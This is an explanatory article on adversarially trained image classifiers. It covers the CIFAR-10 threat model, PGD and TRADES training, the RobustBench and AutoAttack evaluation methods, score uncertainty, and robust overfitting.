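# How robust adversarially trained image classifiers are: CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the apparent ceiling near 70 percent

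## What robust accuracy measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and make few mistakes on simple photographs. In 2013 researchers reported that an attacker can change a network's answer by altering a picture so slightly that a person hardly notices. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training, the best established defence, gives the network newly attacked pictures at every training step so that it learns to label them correctly.

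Much of the work on this defence uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers train networks on 50,000 of them and use the other 10,000 for testing. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly both before and after an attack.

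On the public leaderboard RobustBench, an ordinary network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The best adversarially trained networks reach a robust accuracy in the low to mid-70s percent, and researchers disagree on whether that is close to a limit.

### The attacker's budget

A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, with three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue). The standard attacker may change all of them, but none by more than 8. Networks usually work with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so this perturbation budget is usually written as ε = 8/255. It is called an ℓ∞ bound because the ℓ∞ norm of a list of numbers is the size of its largest entry, and the budget limits only the largest change.

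An attacker can move a pale blue sky pixel with the values (135, 206, 235) anywhere between (127, 198, 227) and (143, 214, 243), and both ends are still pale blue. A nearly black pixel at (5, 5, 5) can go down to (0, 0, 0) or up to (13, 13, 13). Each shift is at most about 3% of the full range, but the attack is effective because it coordinates thousands of them. Even if the attacker sticks to whole numbers, most values have 17 possible settings, which gives up to 17 to the power 3,072 versions of a single image. That number has almost 3,800 digits, so nobody can try every version.

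The rest of the threat model, or the rules for the attacker, covers what the attacker knows. The attacker is "white-box", which means he has the complete network, including its weights, and can run any calculation on it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, also assumes that no change within the budget alters an image's true class. If that assumption fails for some images, no classifier can get a perfect score, and part of the later argument about a ceiling depends on this.

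### Training against the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into a single objective:

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker's change is δ, and S is the set of all changes within the budget. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is, and E is the average over images. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker looks for the change that makes the loss as large as possible, while in the outer part the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case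 loss small on average. If δ is fixed at zero, the formula describes ordinary training.

No one knows how to solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, approximates it by repeating one small move:

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(θ, x(t), y) ) ]

The gradient ∇L gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every value moves up or down by the same step α. The projection Π then brings any value that has left the budget back within it. Suppose a value starts at 100 and the attacker can move it anywhere from 92 to 108. PGD begins at a random point in that range, such as 103, and moves in steps of 2. If the gradient points up each time, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. All the other values move at the same time,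 and the loss depends on them jointly, so a value that has been rising may later fall.

Mądry and colleagues trained with seven such steps of size 2. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used ten for the network that ranks first on the leaderboard, at 73.71% (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step and so needs much less computation, but it works poorly for training at this budget. When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images alone, their networks fitted the narrow range of changes that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD.

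After PGD produces an attacked image, the trainer updates the weights on that image as in ordinary training, and the next round of attacks starts from scratch against the updated network. By Danskin's theorem, this update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on their observation that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

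Many of the strongest networks replace the Mądry objective with a variant called TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began from the observation that a network can fail on an attacked image in two ways. Either it already mislabels the clean image, or it labels the clean image correctly but the image lies so near the network's decision boundary that an allowed change carries it across. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

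CE( f(x), y ) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image, and f(x) is the network's set of class probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. So the second term penalises the network when an attack changes its probabilities, whether or not its original prediction was correct. Because this term doesn't use labels, it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

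The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, controls how much training favors robustness over clean accuracy. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, at ten weights and attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD. Clean accuracy was 91.3% and robust accuracy 26.5% at β = 0.1, compared with 87.0% and 44.7% at β = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5. Raising β from 1 to 5 thus increased robust accuracy by about six points and reduced clean accuracy by about five.

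They also give a toy case in which the conflict is total. The data lie on a line where the correct class alternates, and each stretch is exactly as long as the farthest the attacker can move a point. A classifier that labels every point correctly gets every point wrong under attack, because the attacker can always move a point into the other class. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack. Photographs of frogs and ships hardly alternate like that at a distance of 8/255, so the example proves that such a conflict can exist, but not how much of it CIFAR-10 contains.

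### Why every score is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a network is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every change the budget allows. One successful attack is enough to show that an image doesn't count towards this share, but a failed attack proves little, since it may have missed a change that causes an error. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. A better attack can lower the measured figure but never raise it, as long as the tester also counts the successes of earlier attacks.

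Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. To check whether stronger attacks were likely, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The losses it reached were tightly clustered, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. This has proved fairly accurate for their own network, which RobustBench lists at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

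The conjecture held up less well on the TRADES network. Zhang and colleagues measured its robust accuracy at 56.61% with 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% with 1,000 steps, so the figure looked settled. RobustBench, which uses a different set of attacks, lists the same network at 53.08%, more than three points lower.

Sometimes the gap is far larger. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compares two training runs on CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes, that differed only in their random seed. The first network scored 24.4% under ten steps of PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The second scored 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack, so choosing by PGD score would have selected the network with about half the robustness. The second network's loss surface had become so jagged that the gradient no longer pointed towards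 harmful changes, a fault known as gradient masking. An attack that uses no gradients found those changes easily. Seven runs in ten had this fault at those settings (β = 3 and batches of 256 images), and none did at β = 6.

Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, image by image, that no allowed change can alter the classifier's answer. The leaderboard includes one small five-layer network built for this purpose. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and its AutoAttack score is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.4 points. However, training it this way left its clean accuracy at only 44.73%. Croce and colleagues note that for networks not trained for certification, the provable figures often fall far below the real robustness. RobustBench does not measure these figures, so the AutoAttack scores in the seventies are upper bounds with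 no useful lower bounds.

### RobustBench's rules and columns

A weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is, so comparisons across papers meant little when each team chose its own attack. Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench to run the same test on every submitted network, independently of the submitters. To make a single test fair, they accept only networks that meet three conditions.

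The first condition is that the network has usable gradients. A defence that rounds its input to a few coarse levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has nothing to follow even though harmful changes still exist. Second, the network must be deterministic. Random components make the gradient noisy, and they make robust accuracy itself ambiguous, since the same image may get different labels on different runs. The last condition excludes networks that run an optimisation loop on each incoming image, because computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation. Croce and colleagues say that, in their experience, defences that break these conditions mostly make attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the field against some ideas and say they will relax them once a reliable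 standard test for such defences exists. Entrants must also publish a paper and provide the trained weights, though the leaderboard can temporarily list a network without weights, marked as unverified.

For each network, the leaderboard gives the clean accuracy (labelled "standard accuracy"), the AutoAttack robust accuracy and the best known robust accuracy. It ranks networks by the last of these, which is the lowest credible figure from any evaluation, including adaptive attacks designed for that particular defence. The second-place network has a higher AutoAttack accuracy than the leader, 75.28% compared with 73.71%, but ranks below it because a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

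A further column flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. The flag appears when Square Attack, the only attack in the set that uses no gradients, lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, which is a symptom of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues introduced the flag after testing a defence called k-winners-take-all. The defence's originally reported score was 52.4%, but they measured 18.50% with AutoAttack and 7.40% after restarting Square Attack 30 times.

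The "Extra data" column is easy to misread because it covers only additional photographs, not generated images. The top-ranked network is marked "no" even though it trained on 300 million generated images, which are mentioned only in a note under the title.

Most entries in the architecture column are wide residual networks, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016). These are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and each block of layers adds its output to its input through a skip connection. In the name WRN-n-k, n is the number of convolutional layers and k is the width as a multiple of a base design with 16, 32 and 64 channels in its three stages. WRN-70-16 has 70 layers and 256, 512 and 1,024 channels. The number of weights grows in proportion to the depth and to the square of the width. WRN-28-10, the usual mid-sized choice,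 has 36.5 million weights, and WRN-70-16 has 267 million by Bartoldson and colleagues' count.

### How much a few tenths of a point mean

Even with a perfect attack, measured robust accuracy would be somewhat uncertain, because the 10,000 test images are only a sample of those that could have been collected. The standard error of a score p on n images is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. It estimates the typical distance between that score and the score on an unlimited supply of similar images. For the leader's 73.71% on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 72.8% to 74.6%.

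Small samples give much less precise estimates. In the guide to the RobustBench software, Croce and colleagues attack a network on 50 images. The network labels 46 correctly before the attacks. The first attack fools it on 19 of those and the second on one more, leaving 26 correct, or 52%. On the full test set, the same network scores 59.53% against the complete AutoAttack, even though that test is harder. The standard error on 50 images is seven points, which is enough to account for the difference.

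Adjacent networks on the leaderboard often differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point. The networks in fourth and fifth place score 71.07% and 70.69%, a difference of 38 images. If each had been tested on its own random sample, the standard error of the difference would be 0.64 points, and a gap of 0.38 could easily be due to chance. But both were tested on the same 10,000 images, and an image that is fragile for one network tends to be fragile for the other. Only images on which one network succeeds and the other fails affect the difference, so the standard error shrinks to roughly the square root of their number, divided by 10,000. If the two networks disagree on 1,000 images, the standard error is 0.32 points and the gap could still be due to chance. If they disagree on 300, it is 0.17 points and the gap is more than twice the standard error. The leaderboard publishes only totals,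 so a reader cannot tell which case applies. The three-point gap between first and fifth place is too large to be explained by sampling error, however many images the networks disagree on.

The attack and the training also introduce chance variation. AutoAttack has random elements, but when Croce and colleagues repeated it with four seeds on a WRN-28-10, the score varied by only about 0.016 points, or one or two images. Training has a larger effect, because a leaderboard entry is normally one trained copy of a network, and a second copy from the same recipe would score a little differently. Zhang and colleagues report spreads of 0.07 to 0.33 points for their ResNet-18 results with β between 1 and 5, apparently from repeated runs. If two recipes are compared using one copy of each, a 0.3-point lead could disappear on retraining.

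## AutoAttack and the effect of the attack on the score

Random variation in sampling and training changes measured robust accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point, but a better attack can lower it by thirty points or more. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested more than 50 networks from 35 papers using AutoAttack with the same settings for every network. Almost every network was less robust than originally reported.

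Forty-nine of the networks were deterministic. Of these, 43 were trained against ℓ∞ attacks and six against ℓ2 attacks, which limit the overall size of the change instead of its largest entry. Croce and Hein used the original weights when available and otherwise retrained the network with the original code. AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original paper in 48 of the 49 cases. The reduction was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. In the other case AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original evaluation ran a version of PGD for 200 iterations from 180 starting points, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

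The re-test also changed which defences looked best. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two highest reported scores were 68.7% and 66.9%. Under AutoAttack those networks scored 36.45% and 26.93%, below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' much older network. The network with the highest AutoAttack score, 59.53%, had a reported score of only 62.5%. Of the 25 networks in this group, nine lost more than 10 points, while the other 16 lost a median of 2.9. Some of the smaller losses may be sampling error, since several of the original papers had tested only part of the test set.

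A few defences failed almost completely. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported 32.32% robust accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 0.28%. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2020) fell from 15.5% to 0.26%. RobustBench still lists both, along with a manifold-regularisation method at 1.35% and a clustering method, ClusTR, at 0.00%. All four label about 90% of clean images correctly, but under attack they do barely better than a network with no defence.

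Croce and Hein also tested defences with random components, which RobustBench excludes. They averaged 20 gradients at each step of the attack to reduce the effect of the randomness. All nine robust accuracy results were lower than the published ones, seven of them by more than 10 points. ME-Net's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 26.3%, even though the defence included adversarial training.

### Why earlier tests overstated robustness

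Most of the original papers used PGD or weaker versions of it. A test with too few steps misses harmful changes, which is why the Mądry network's score dropped when the attack went from seven steps to twenty. But with a fixed step size, adding steps helps only up to a point. Large steps cross the allowed range quickly and then keep jumping over the best points, while small steps climb to whatever high point is nearby. Croce and Hein found that the loss levelled off after a few iterations at most step sizes, and that extremely small steps kept climbing for longer but ended up no higher. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading guide to an attack's strength. The best step size also varied between networks, so a tester who didn't tune it could easily run a weak attack without knowing.

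The cross-entropy loss causes a different problem. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose an image has the logits (5, 3, 1, 0) and the first class is correct. The network gives that class a probability of 0.86, so the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit has size 1 − 0.86, or about 0.14.

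Multiplying all the logits by 10 keeps the order of the classes the same for every possible image, so the network makes the same decisions and is exactly as robust. But the probability of the correct class is now so close to 1 that the gradient shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a very small gradient works as well as a large one unless the computer rounds it to zero. Computers usually work in single precision, which cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵. Multiplying the original logits by 100 makes the largest wrong-class probability about 10⁻⁸⁷. The computer rounds this to zero and the correct class's probability to one, so the whole gradient becomes zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, and the tester counts the image as robust.

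The cross-entropy gradient of a network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019) was zero for almost every pixel value, so 100 iterations of PGD had little effect. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, which leaves every decision unchanged, the same attack became much more effective. The 2019 paper had reported a robust accuracy of 43.17%, close to AutoAttack's 40.22%, because it did not rely on cross-entropy alone. An attack that did would have given a figure near 80%.

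### The four attacks

AutoAttack combines four attacks and requires no tuning. The first is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, or APGD-CE, which makes the same basic move as PGD but adjusts the step size as it runs. Its first step is 2ε, or 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, enough to carry a value across its whole allowed range. Each later move combines three quarters of a new gradient step with a quarter of the previous move.

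APGD runs for 100 iterations, with checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss (16 or fewer of the first 22). To avoid cycling, it also halves the step size if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last checkpoint. After each halving, it restarts from the best point found so far, so the search is wide at first and later concentrates on one area. If every checkpoint leads to a halving, the step size falls to 1/16 of its initial value after iteration 70 and 1/64 after iteration 87.

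Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum), giving each attack 100 iterations and five restarts. With cross-entropy loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, on which PGD worked best with a very large step. Steps that large make PGD behave much like a random search, which depends less on a good gradient.

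The second attack is APGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Croce and Hein designed it to stay the same when the logits are rescaled:

DLR = − ( z_y − largest wrong logit ) / ( z(1) − z(3) )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z(1) and z(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 10 gives −(50 − 30)/(50 − 10), which is still −0.5. Adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the loss either. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the network labels the image correctly and positive when it doesn't. An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator of this fraction, so it changes with the scale of the logits. It performed up to 21 points worse than DLR on some networks and never more than 5 points better.

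AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = − ( z_y − z_t ) / ( z(1) − ( z(3) + z(4) )/2 )

The denominator has to change because the original one fails if the target is the third-ranked class. In the example, the loss would be −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1), and it would stay at −1 as long as the order of the logits did not change. With the new denominator, it is −4/4.5, or about −0.89, and the attack can raise it. AutoAttack runs 100 iterations against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10. Targeting helped on 35 of the 36 networks that Croce and Hein compared on photographic datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. One network scored 48.41% against untargeted APGD-DLR with five restarts and 35.93% against the targeted version.

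The third attack, targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest change to the image that makes the classifier assign the target label. It succeeds if that change fits within the budget. At each iteration, it treats the boundary between the correct class and the target class as flat to find a nearby point on the other side. The untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every iteration, which is impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore uses the targeted version, again with nine targets.

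Square Attack, the last of the four, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that move the network's scores in the attacker's favour. On ordinary adversarially trained networks it is the weakest of the four by a wide margin, but it still works when the gradients are useless.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for six CIFAR-10 networks, as percentages of the test images. "Softmax" is the version of the network in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) without adversarial training, and "Bilateral" is the network from *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019), whose claimed score was 66.9%. The budget is 8/255 for Mądry, Bilateral and Softmax, and 0.031 (about 7.9/255) for the others.

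| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| Bilateral | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Level Sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
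| Softmax | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

The choice of loss alone can greatly change how well an attack works. On the Softmax network, APGD succeeded on only about 4% of images with cross-entropy but on every image with targeted DLR. FAB had no effect on the k-winners-take-all network, whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes, while Square worked well. On the Bilateral network, accuracy under the four attacks combined is more than two points lower than under any single attack, because the attacks succeeded on different images. Targeted APGD-DLR was the most dependable attack across all 49 networks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while APGD-CE was as much as 89 points behind.

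The results for TRADES, a network without masked gradients, show how much each change strengthened the attack. Zhang and colleagues had measured a robust accuracy of 56.43% with 1,000 steps of PGD. APGD-CE lowered this to 55.28% in 100 iterations. Changing the loss to DLR, with five restarts, lowered it to 54.04%, and targeting each wrong class in turn lowered it to 53.10%. FAB, Square and APGD-CE together removed only another 0.02 points, or two images. The better step sizes, the new loss and the targeting each contributed about one point, but this division is approximate because the number of restarts differed between the tests.

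*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also found that no loss was reliable on its own. Switching from cross-entropy to the Carlini–Wagner loss within a single PGD run lowered robust accuracy by 1.05 points on average compared with using one loss throughout, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39 points.

### What weaker tests miss

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but researchers still publish results from weaker attacks. How much a weaker attack raises the score depends on how the network was trained. On three networks trained with multi-step attacks, APGD-CE alone gives a score higher than AutoAttack's by 0.7 points (Mądry), 2.2 points (TRADES) and 3.6 points (*Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, 2020). PGD with a fixed step is usually weaker than APGD-CE, so it would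 usually give a larger gap.

The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy can be much larger for networks trained on one-step attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) introduces a modified FGSM meant to prevent the failure seen in training on plain FGSM. A WRN-28-10 trained with it scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a gap of almost nine points. The same architecture trained with plain FGSM had a clean accuracy of 84.89% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 0.00%. The AutoAttack figures are averages over three training runs, so an unlucky seed is unlikely to explain them.

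Some evaluations use shortened versions of AutoAttack. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) cut the iterations from 100 to 40, left out FAB and tested on a fixed quarter of the CIFAR images. Wang estimates that the resulting figures are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. The top CIFAR-10 network scored 74.1% instead of 73.71%, and the fifth-placed one scored 71.3% instead of 70.69%. Half a point is enough to lift the fifth-placed network above the fourth, so figures from the short test are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

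Wang attributes the excess to borderline images that survive the shorter attack, but the choice of images could explain it just as well. A weaker attack would not normally produce a lower score on the same images, yet two of Wang's three baseline networks on CIFAR-100 scored lower than on RobustBench (38.6% compared with 39.18%, and 31.5% compared with 31.91%). Drawing 2,500 images from a set of 10,000 gives a standard error of about 0.8 points relative to the full set, which is more than the whole excess. Leaving out FAB probably matters little for such networks, since it fooled few extra images on TRADES.

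A weak attack may be good enough for a broad comparison. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured the robustness of 326 ImageNet networks with FGSM and PGD, and reached very similar conclusions when they checked against AutoAttack. Most of the differences they study are between families of networks, such as those with and without adversarial training. A much more exact test is needed to separate leaderboard entries that differ by a few tenths of a point.

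The score also depends on what the attacker knows. AutoAttack has the network's weights, while a "black-box" attacker can see only its outputs or has to prepare the attack on a substitute network and hope that it transfers. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, ran 13 black-box attacks against ImageNet networks at a budget of 4/255. One of the strongest transfer attacks, LGV, succeeded on 87.39% of images against an undefended network but on only 2.17% against an adversarially trained one from 2020. The success rate of another attack, BASES, against the most robust networks rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when it used adversarially trained substitutes. Networks that do well under AutoAttack also did well against these attacks, so the AutoAttack score is still a useful, if pessimistic, guide to how a network will hold up against an attacker without the weights.

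### What stronger attacks still find

Stronger attacks have so far lowered AutoAttack's figures very little on plain adversarially trained networks. About five months before Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) used MultiTargeted, a form of PGD that aims at different wrong classes in turn. It lowered the accuracy of the Mądry network to 44.03% and that of TRADES to 53.07%, each 0.01 points below AutoAttack's figure, a difference of one image in 10,000.

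RobustBench lists 11 CIFAR-10 networks whose authors ran both AutoAttack and MultiTargeted and got a lower robust accuracy than the leaderboard's own AutoAttack run. The reductions range from 0.01 to 0.13 points, with a median of 0.04, or four images. AutoAttack's result can vary by an image or two between runs, so the smallest reductions may be due to chance.

This agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove that little remains to be found. MultiTargeted and the strongest part of AutoAttack both follow gradients towards chosen classes, so they could miss the same images. Certified networks provide a more independent check. Croce and Hein tested one on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. Its proven robust accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so no attack could lower the latter by more than 0.64 points. However, this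 network was trained to make such a proof possible, and AutoAttack may be less exact on the large networks at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

AutoAttack leaves more room for improvement on datasets with many classes, because it targets only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, and these aren't always the easiest to reach. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) introduces a method, MALT, that chooses the targets differently. For each candidate class, MALT divides the gap between its logit and the current class's logit by the size of the difference between the two gradients. The gradient difference measures how quickly changing the image can close the gap, so the quotient estimates how large a change the attack needs.

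Suppose the current class has a logit of 10. Class A has a logit of 8, and its gap to the current class closes by 1 for each unit of change to the image. Class B has a logit of 4, but its gap closes by 6 per unit. Reaching class A therefore takes two units of change, while reaching class B takes one. AutoAttack would rank A first, whereas MALT would rank B first.

For a linear classifier, Melamed and colleagues prove that this rule finds the class that requires the smallest change in ℓ2 distance. The rule is an approximation for neural networks, which aren't linear. To check how good the approximation is, they moved test images in 100 small steps towards the edge of the budget and measured how much the gradient changed. It changed very little in random directions and more in the directions an attacker would take, but a linear approximation still stayed close to the network's outputs.

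MALT computes this ratio for the 100 classes with the highest logits and then runs APGD with the DLR loss against the best nine. It uses none of AutoAttack's other attacks. For an image that survives everything, MALT needs 1,900 forward or backward passes through the network, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack, more than half of which are Square's 5,000 tries. Melamed and colleagues measured these results on ImageNet at 4/255, where Swin is a family of Vision Transformers, ConvNeXt is a family of convolutional networks, and the plus sign marks networks from a separate study:

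| Network | AutoAttack | MALT | Extra images fooled | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 | 5.2× |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 | 5.2× |
| ConvNeXt-L+ | 57.96% | 57.94% | 1 | 4.9× |
| Swin-B | 56.56% | 56.54% | 1 | 5.0× |
| ConvNeXt-B+ | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 | 5.0× |

The test set had 5,000 images, so MALT fooled each network on at most three that AutoAttack had missed. It also succeeded on every image where AutoAttack had succeeded. In two of the new cases, the target classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, so AutoAttack had never tried them. Extending the search from 100 candidate classes to all 1,000 left the Swin-L figure at 59.84%.

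On CIFAR-100, MALT was about 3.5 times as fast as AutoAttack. The advantage is smaller there because more images fail early and never go through AutoAttack's slower parts. MALT lowered the top network's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, and the largest reduction among the four networks tested was 0.07 points. RobustBench now uses MALT's result as the best known robust accuracy for that network and one other. On CIFAR-10, each image has only nine wrong classes and AutoAttack already tries them all, so a better choice of targets would not help.

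*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) tests networks with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest change that causes an error. But AutoAttack is still the usual reference, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool. The larger score reductions on RobustBench, such as the two points that the second-placed CIFAR-10 network lost, come from adaptive attacks on networks with extra components that interfere with the gradient.

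## Wide residual networks trained on photographs, 2018 to 2020

Between 2018 and 2020, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.04% to 65.87%, according to RobustBench. The starting point is the WRN-34-10 of Mądry and colleagues, which has a clean accuracy of 87.14%. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 TRADES network, which has the same architecture, has 53.08% robust accuracy and 84.92% clean accuracy. Much of this nine-point gain turned out to depend on when the researchers stopped training, though it had seemed to come from a better loss.

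### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, extra epochs (passes through the training images) rarely make a network worse on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that extra epochs of adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy. They trained a wide residual network for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD, dividing the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test images jumped to 56.8% soon after the first cut and then fell to 48.6% by the end.

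Meanwhile the network kept getting better at labelling attacked training images, and its clean test accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so neither measure showed the problem. Rice and colleagues called the effect robust overfitting. It differs from the failure that FGSM training can cause, in which a stronger attack fools the network even on its training images.

Robust accuracy peaked and then fell during training on every dataset tested. It fell from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet at 4/255 it fell from 37.3% to about 14.5%, though the final figure varied a lot between epochs. Lowering the learning rate more gradually reduced the peak without preventing the fall. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network raised the peak to 58.2% and the final figure to 51.2%, but robust accuracy still fell by seven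 points.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. The public TRADES code does this implicitly, because it ends training one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES for longer, its robust accuracy fell by about six points, to 49.4%. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best epoch, scored 57.7% under 20 steps of PGD, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% for TRADES. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the recent gains over plain adversarial training. Their WRN-34-20 has a clean accuracy of 85.34% and a robust accuracy of 53.42% on RobustBench, slightly above TRADES, although the network is twice as wide.

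TRADES kept a small advantage under a stronger test. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained the same WRN-28-10 with both methods, used early stopping for each, and attacked the trained models with AutoAttack's two APGD attacks and MultiTargeted. TRADES scored 51.91% and plain adversarial training 50.80%. The TRADES loss therefore seems to add about one point. Early stopping probably accounts for most of the other eight, though other differences between the original recipes may have contributed.

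Choosing the best epoch by its test score would be a form of cheating, but it makes little difference here. Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without 1,000 of the training images and used those images to decide when to stop. The resulting network scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the epoch with the best test score.

They also tried the standard methods for reducing overfitting on this network, and most did no better than early stopping alone, even when combined with it. Penalties on large weights gave a best robust accuracy of 51.4% or 53.6%, depending on the type of penalty. Cutout, which hides a patch of each training image, gave 53.3%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 53.7%. Adding 500,000 photographs to the training set gave 59.8%. Early stopping was still necessary with the added photographs because robust accuracy varied by almost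 ten percentage points between epochs late in training.

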